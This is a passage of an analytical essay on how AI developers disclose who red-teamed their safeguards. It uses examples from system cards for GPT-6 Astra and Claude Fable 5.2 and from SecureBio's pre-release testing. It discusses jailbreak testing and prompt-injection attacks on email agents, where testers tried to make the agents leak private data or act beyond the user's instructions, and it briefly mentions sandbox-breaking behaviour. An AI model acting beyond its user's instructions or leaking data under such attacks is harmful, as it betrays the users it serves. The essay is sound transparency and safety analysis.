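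A better compromise is for the table of results to combine only attacking skill and earlier work with the developer, and for the report to give languages, nationalities and subjects as totals for the whole team. Three "new professional attackers" from an open call would be hard to identify if the report gave no other details about them. If a combination would still identify someone, the developer can leave it out and say so.

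### Commercial secrets

Most of the fields reveal very little about how a company's safeguards work or what it pays for testing, which it may not want competitors to learn. For example, knowing that 24 people attacked a filter for 456 hours wouldn't enable a competitor to rebuild it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports and found that each contained useful details that the others lacked. Some companies can evidently publish information that others leave out, although that comparison covered benchmark tests rather than red-teaming.

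Pay and access are the most sensitive fields. A developer can describe the pay arrangement without giving the amount, and state whether the testers' firm earns more than a certain share of its income from the developer. It can also report that testers saw a filter's scores without revealing the score at which the filter blocks a message. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly suggests sharing as much detail about safeguards as possible without making them ineffective.

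If something still has to stay secret, the developer can redact it. Staufer and colleagues consider redaction a simple method with plenty of precedents, and the AI Security Institute also expects some public versions to have redactions. SB 53 lets a company remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the company must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Explaining a redaction is much better than leaving a field out without comment, because readers can see what is missing.

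### Help to attackers

A detailed report could show attackers where to concentrate. If new professionals nearly succeeded in eight hours, other professionals may decide the system is worth attacking. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between information hazards, which give people knowledge they could misuse, and attention hazards, which make people aware of an opportunity they hadn't considered.

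The Forum's solution is to share specific vulnerabilities only with the parties who need to know, until the developer has fixed them or a set time, such as 12 months, has passed. A developer could apply the same rule to red-teaming. It could report the testers' number, skills and history with the company at release, because these are of very little use to an attacker, and add the details of successful attacks later.

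But in a footnote, the Forum also lets companies give only high-level participant profiles, depending on how the evaluation turned out. This is understandable when a biological test has revealed a serious danger. If companies did it regularly, though, detailed profiles would appear mostly beside good results, and readers would have little chance to learn what kind of tester tends to break a company's models. A developer can avoid this by deciding before the test which facts about the testers it will publish, and recording any later change.

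Publishing details of the red-teaming is least risky when no attack succeeded, because there is no working attack to reveal. According to the Forum, some experts want more transparency than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, partly so that outsiders can review the claim. The same argument applies to a claim that nobody could get past the safeguards. Readers need the details more in that case than when a developer reports a flaw.

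Danger to the public probably doesn't explain all of the secrecy today. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, the research organisation Epoch AI found that methods and results were often very opaque. It accepts that companies may be trying to avoid helping attackers, but thinks this is unlikely to be the only reason. Companies aren't necessarily hiding bad results, since haste and habit could also be responsible.

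### The work of reporting

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting takes time from evaluators who often have too little already, and that small organisations would find it hardest. One interviewee, who develops evaluations at an AI company, said reports leave out how evaluators were chosen, partly because there isn't enough time and partly because people believe the technical details are enough. The same person said hours and other resources are often hard to measure when the work is chaotic.

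But much of the information already exists. The contract contains the terms on pay and publication, and a sign-up form can record skills, subject knowledge and earlier rounds. The developer's logs show who was active and roughly for how long. For hours, an estimate with a stated range is enough, since readers rarely need to distinguish 440 hours from 470. McCaslin and colleagues reduced their standard for benchmarks to a three-page template, and a form for the eleven fields could be shorter.

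The use of earlier findings is the hardest field to fill in afterwards, because the developer would have to trace old reports through several rounds of training and repair. It is much easier to label each attack with its source when adding it to the training data, and search the labels later.

The amount of detail can also depend on how the developer uses the result. A developer that only lists flaws it has repaired can leave out most of the fields, but it needs them if it presents the testers' failure as evidence that the safeguards work. It should then publish at least a table of active testers, hours and results, divided by the testers' attacking skill and by whether the developer had used their earlier findings. With that table, a reader could do most of the calculations in the invented example.

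Many readers won't do any calculations. Interviewees told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers have little time and often read evaluation reports only at a high level. The report could therefore put its main limitation next to its main result, for example: "No tester found a universal jailbreak, but the only skilled testers with methods new to us had eight hours each."

### Letting an outsider see the full version

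McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. Their proposal concerns benchmark tests, but it would also work for information about red-teamers. A developer could show the third party the testers' names, contracts and earlier reports, which don't belong in a system card.

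The value of such an attestation depends on what the third party checked. If it only read the full report, it can confirm that the public version is a fair summary, but not that the full report is true. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Someone who compared its public figures with its internal test results might have found that they matched. To verify a claim about red-teamers, the third party would need to look at the logs, speak to some testers, and search the safeguards' training data for the testers' earlier attacks.

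The third party also has to be independent of the test. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to attest to a developer's report, but it has red-teamed several developers' models. If its staff were among the testers, another body should check the report, because the Institute would be vouching for a description of its own work.

A third party can sometimes attest to what readers need to know without revealing the underlying data, such as who the testers were or where they worked. For instance, it could state that at least ten professional attackers whose methods the developer had never seen each spent at least 40 hours testing, and that none succeeded. A reader could then calculate an upper bound of 26% on the success rate of similar people.

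Developers should normally publish grouped data, so that readers can reach their own conclusions. They can redact a few details if they mark what they have removed. Attestation by a third party requires readers to trust one more organisation, so it makes most sense for facts that a developer can't safely publish or that outsiders can't check, such as whether the developer trained its filters on the testers' earlier attacks. The third party should name the records it examined and any that the developer refused to show. Without those details, "An independent body has reviewed our red-teaming" would leave readers with the same questions as "external experts tested the assistant".

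## What do published reports disclose?

Developers and outside evaluators already publish some of these facts. Staufer and colleagues checked 20 reports on frontier AI systems from 2023 to 2025 for the information on their audit-card checklist. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote 13 of the reports, and outside evaluators such as METR wrote seven. The researchers scored each report on nine kinds of information, giving 0 for nothing, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one.

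The reports scored highest on the limitations of their tests (an average of 1.30), the scope (1.25) and the procedure (1.15). They scored much lower on who the evaluators were (0.75), the evaluators' access and resources (0.35), and the integrity of the process (0.15), which includes how evaluators were chosen and paid.

Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their background, such as their record in earlier tests. Three covered selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and each of these scored only 1. These three mostly described how companies recruited experts as a human comparison group for the model, rather than how they chose the people who ran the test.

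The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the test was. An organisation that said nobody had reviewed its work, and explained why, would get full marks for reporting on review, while an excellent red-team exercise could score 0 if its organisers wrote nothing about the testers. The survey also covers benchmarks and other tests, so its averages aren't estimates for red-team reports alone.

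Reporting doesn't seem to have improved over the period. The ten earliest reports averaged 0.87 across all nine categories and the ten latest averaged 0.86. This is a rough comparison, because different organisations wrote the earlier and later reports. Practice also varied within a single company. Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 had the highest average of all 20 reports (1.44), while its card for Gemma 2, a smaller model, had one of the lowest (0.56).

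### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed. The comparison covers benchmark tests but not red-teaming, so it shows only how carefully these companies report other evaluations.

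Together, the three reports partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria, but the companies had different strengths, and no single test met more than 11. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. The researchers had picked companies that were already among the most open, so these figures probably overstate how much the industry as a whole discloses.

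Leaving out human scores can change what a result appears to mean. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had reached expert level. When researchers added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though one of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test.

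### OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It was the first model the company placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Much therefore depends on its safeguards. Two days before the release, OpenAI mentioned internal and external red-teaming in *Path to Astra* (2026) and promised to share more about its safeguard testing in the system card.

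OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four exercises in which outsiders tested how well the model and its safeguards resist attack:

- Four private organisations tried to jailbreak the safeguards.
- SecureBio ran a fixed set of harmful and harmless biology requests.
- Gray Swan, a security company, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.
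- A mixture of internal and external teams attacked "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and can handle a user's email and calendar.

| | Four private organisations | SecureBio | Gray Swan | Teams testing dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Number only | Named | Named | Not stated |
| Headcount | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hours | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
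| Skill | Experienced in red-teaming OpenAI's models | Research on biological risks | Develops red-teaming tools and tests | "Highly technical" |
| Prior engagement | Longstanding, over several launches | Had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | "Deeply familiar" with OpenAI's models |
| Use of earlier findings | OpenAI retested known jailbreaks, source not stated | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI changed its policies after the first tests |
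| Pay | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Publication rights | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

"Not stated" means only that the card's account of the exercise omits the information. OpenAI may well have recorded the hours, and its contracts may let some testers publish. The card's chapter on safeguards is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI says the full report contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to omit how an attack worked, but a weak reason to omit how many people attempted it.

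OpenAI does give head counts for other groups in the same card. Twelve experts with doctorates provided a human comparison for a biology test, 14 outside experts answered a survey about thresholds, and 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists attended a two-day workshop. OpenAI also estimates that part of its automated red-teaming took 200,000 hours of computing on a standard type of chip, but it gives no comparable figure for the human attackers.

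One company's card shows that a developer can publish a long, detailed safety report and still leave readers unable to calculate how strong the evidence is when red-teamers find no problems. Because the card covers only that company, we can't infer from it what Anthropic, Google or Meta disclose about their own red-teamers.

### A clean result from four organisations

OpenAI reports that none of the four private organisations found a jailbreak that met its criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to make the model give help that OpenAI's policies block and leave it able to do the task well. For cybersecurity, OpenAI checked the second condition with ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

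The second condition is sensible, because a jailbreak that leaves the model confused isn't much use to a criminal. But it also means the clean result applies only to serious jailbreaks. The testers may have found milder ones, and OpenAI doesn't report how many attacks met the first condition but failed the second.

SecureBio's test in the same card shows how much the definition matters. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered the rest. This doesn't contradict the four organisations' result, because SecureBio chose the requests by its own standard. SecureBio had also noted when assessing an earlier model that such answers can vary a lot in risk.

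The passage on the four organisations is unusually open about their earlier work with OpenAI. OpenAI presents the long relationships as a strength, because testers learn its policies and safeguards over several launches and refine their attacks. It also asks testers to submit their attacks so that it can reproduce and fix them, and it checks each new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The four organisations' past attacks have probably helped to shape Astra's safeguards, although OpenAI doesn't specify whose jailbreaks it used. If so, their failure is weaker evidence than it first appears that attackers who haven't worked with OpenAI would also fail.

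The testers' access has the opposite effect, because they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack and ordinary users can't. A reader can tell that both effects are present, but not which is larger.

The missing headcount makes an even bigger difference. If each organisation's staff work so similarly that they count as one tester, there were effectively four testers, and the 95% upper bound on the success rate of similar attackers is 53%. If each organisation supplied ten people who worked independently, which the passage also allows, the bound is 7%.

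OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, using automated searches with privileged access to the model's reasoning and to internal safeguard policies. It then put countermeasures in place. The passage about the outside organisations gives no dates, so a reader can't tell whether they attacked the system before or after the countermeasures. If it was before, they missed attacks that OpenAI's software found, though those attacks might not have been serious enough to meet the criteria.

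### Held-out attackers, but only automated ones

When the attackers are AI models, OpenAI does distinguish those used in training from new ones. In one test with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had not contributed to Astra's training data, so that OpenAI could see whether Astra's resistance carried over to attacks it hadn't trained on. In another test, which used conversations of several turns, none of the attackers had contributed to the training data, and they differed considerably from those that had.

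The card's summary table combines the two halves of the fixed set. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without separate figures for each half, Astra's refusal rate on the unfamiliar attacks in the held-out half could be anywhere from 83%, if all its failures came from that half, to 100%, if none did.

The fixed prompts also test the model alone, without the filters and monitoring that surround it in the released product. The human red-teamers attacked the fuller system, so their result is more relevant to real attackers. But OpenAI doesn't report a held-out group of people. It has evidently accepted the reasoning for using fresh teams and applied it where fresh attackers are easy to get.

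### A list of flaws from the tests of dots

The passage on dots is easier to interpret because the testers found problems. They posed as colleagues and online services and tried to make the agents reveal private data or act beyond the user's instructions. Some attacks, such as attempts to send data from a company address to a personal one, failed every time. But in the first round, the testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures and asked users for confirmation. OpenAI changed its policies and retested selected scenarios.

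These weaknesses are real whoever found them, but two of OpenAI's other claims in the passage depend on who did the testing. The company reports that its new policies dealt with the problems in the scenarios it tested, but they might not stop a different team using different scenarios. It also acknowledges that some weaknesses remain and justifies the release partly by how hard they are to exploit. It says the attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques, and were often difficult to reproduce.

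How reassuring this is depends on how long the testers tried. OpenAI calls them highly technical but doesn't give their hours.

### Why a tester's name is not enough

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and only approved organisations can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

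Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model before release. Naming the organisations is more useful than writing "external experts", because readers can look up each one's record. But the tests could have measured the model's abilities, its tendency to misbehave or its resistance to jailbreaks, and only tests of jailbreak resistance would be evidence about Fable's safeguards.

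In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic claims that the safeguards are just as robust. Both could be true if the new filters are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But the filters could also have become more permissive, which would make them easier for skilled attackers to get past. To judge Anthropic's claim, a reader would need to know who attacked both versions, for how long, and whether Anthropic had seen their methods.

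OpenAI's card for Astra similarly lists the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as outside evaluators of the model's alignment, meaning whether the model itself behaves as intended. Irregular tested its hacking ability. None of these entries describes an attempt to get past the safeguards against misuse.

The version tested can also differ from the one released. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR received an early version of the model that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Using a stronger version to test for dangerous abilities errs on the side of caution. In a test of safeguards, an early version could be easier or harder to break than the final one.

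The same card reports a biology exercise in which 16 people worked on each of two scenarios. Thirteen in one and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. The exercise measured what the model could help people do, so the figures can't be used to judge a jailbreak test. But they show that Anthropic, like OpenAI, can publish the number of people in a safety exercise without naming anyone.

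A summary can also present a clean result without the facts readers need to interpret it. Anthropic states in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The sentence doesn't specify who looked or for how long, though an executive summary has to leave most details to later chapters.

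### From counting people to counting organisations

In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that testers explored what the model could do, looked for new risks, and stress-tested safeguards that were still in development. It also published how many people took part, how many languages they spoke, and which versions of the model they used. In the fourth phase, they used the phone app's voice mode so that they would have the same experience as real users.

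Two years later, the same company's Astra card gave the number of organisations in its main jailbreak test, but no headcount or languages. It explained more about the testers' access, their relationship with the company and what counted as a serious jailbreak. This helps readers understand why the testers might have done unusually well or badly, though they learn less about how varied the group was than they do from the GPT-4o figures.

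Two examples from one company don't establish a trend, and the change may partly reflect who does the testing. A developer has a list of the individuals it recruits, but when it hires firms it may never learn how many staff each one assigned, though it could ask. The two cards also describe different kinds of testing, since GPT-4o's red-teamers explored a new speech product and Astra's tried to break mature safeguards.

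Other companies' disclosures varied over the same period. Brundage and colleagues found that Google DeepMind often did not name its outside testers. Anthropic published detailed figures on the testers in its Constitutional Classifiers programme, but it did so in a research paper about a prototype, where readers expect a full account of the method, rather than in a card for a product launch.

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks. If several companies adopted the same definition of a serious jailbreak, readers could compare their claims more easily, but they would still need to know who had searched for the jailbreaks.

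### Whether outside evaluators fill the gaps

An outside evaluator can publish what a developer leaves out, but the survey by Staufer and colleagues gives little sign that evaluators say more about themselves. Dividing the 20 reports by author gives these averages, on the same scale from 0 to 2:

| | 13 developers' reports | 7 outside evaluators' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations of the test | 1.08 | 1.71 |
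| Who the evaluators were | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Access and resources | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Selection, pay and conflicts of interest | 0.23 | 0 |

The outside evaluators were more open than the developers about the limits of their tests, but they disclosed less about who they were and how they came to do the work. None of the seven reports scored above zero for selection, pay and conflicts of interest. With so few reports, one or two different scores would change the averages noticeably, and evaluators such as METR may assume that readers already know them. Even so, an evaluator's independence is the main reason to trust its report over a developer's, and these evaluators gave readers little information for judging it.

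An outside tester's report can add detail about what was tested and when. SecureBio's more recent *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the successor that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. SecureBio lists the configurations it tested, from a version with no biological safeguards to versions with all safeguards switched on. It also gives the dates on which it received access (26 October), delivered preliminary findings (30 October), received updated versions (6 November) and delivered its final report (13 November).

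These dates show that SecureBio spent 15 weekdays on the whole assessment, while the EU's code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. SecureBio had the updated versions for only a week, so its conclusions about them are based on less testing than the overall period suggests.

SecureBio also reports a weakness in one layer of the model's safeguards. It tested whether the model would help someone evade screening, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off so that only the model's own training could make it refuse. An early version rarely refused. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request on the same test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout.

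The new version did improve, from rarely refusing to always refusing, but OpenAI knew which test the earlier version had failed. OpenAI may have fixed the underlying problem, or the new version may mainly refuse the kind of request SecureBio makes. Requests from a different team, which OpenAI had no chance to prepare for, would help show which. Readers can raise this question only because SecureBio published the order of events.

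OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of the release. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it adjusted how readily the models refuse high-risk requests after noticing that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. This may or may not refer to what SecureBio found. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the problem, but the passage doesn't show who noticed it or when. SecureBio reports both for the weakness it found.

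SecureBio published its report on 2 December, 15 days after the model became available to the public. Anyone who had to decide on release day whether to trust the safeguards had only the developer's account. A later report can still correct that account and inform decisions about the next model, but only if readers know it exists.

Naming testers gives them credit and also helps readers learn more about them. A reader who sees SecureBio's name in a system card can look for SecureBio's own report, and one who sees Irregular's name can connect it with the faulty test environments that several developers disclosed in 2026. Readers cannot do this for the four private organisations that tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra, because those organisations are not named.
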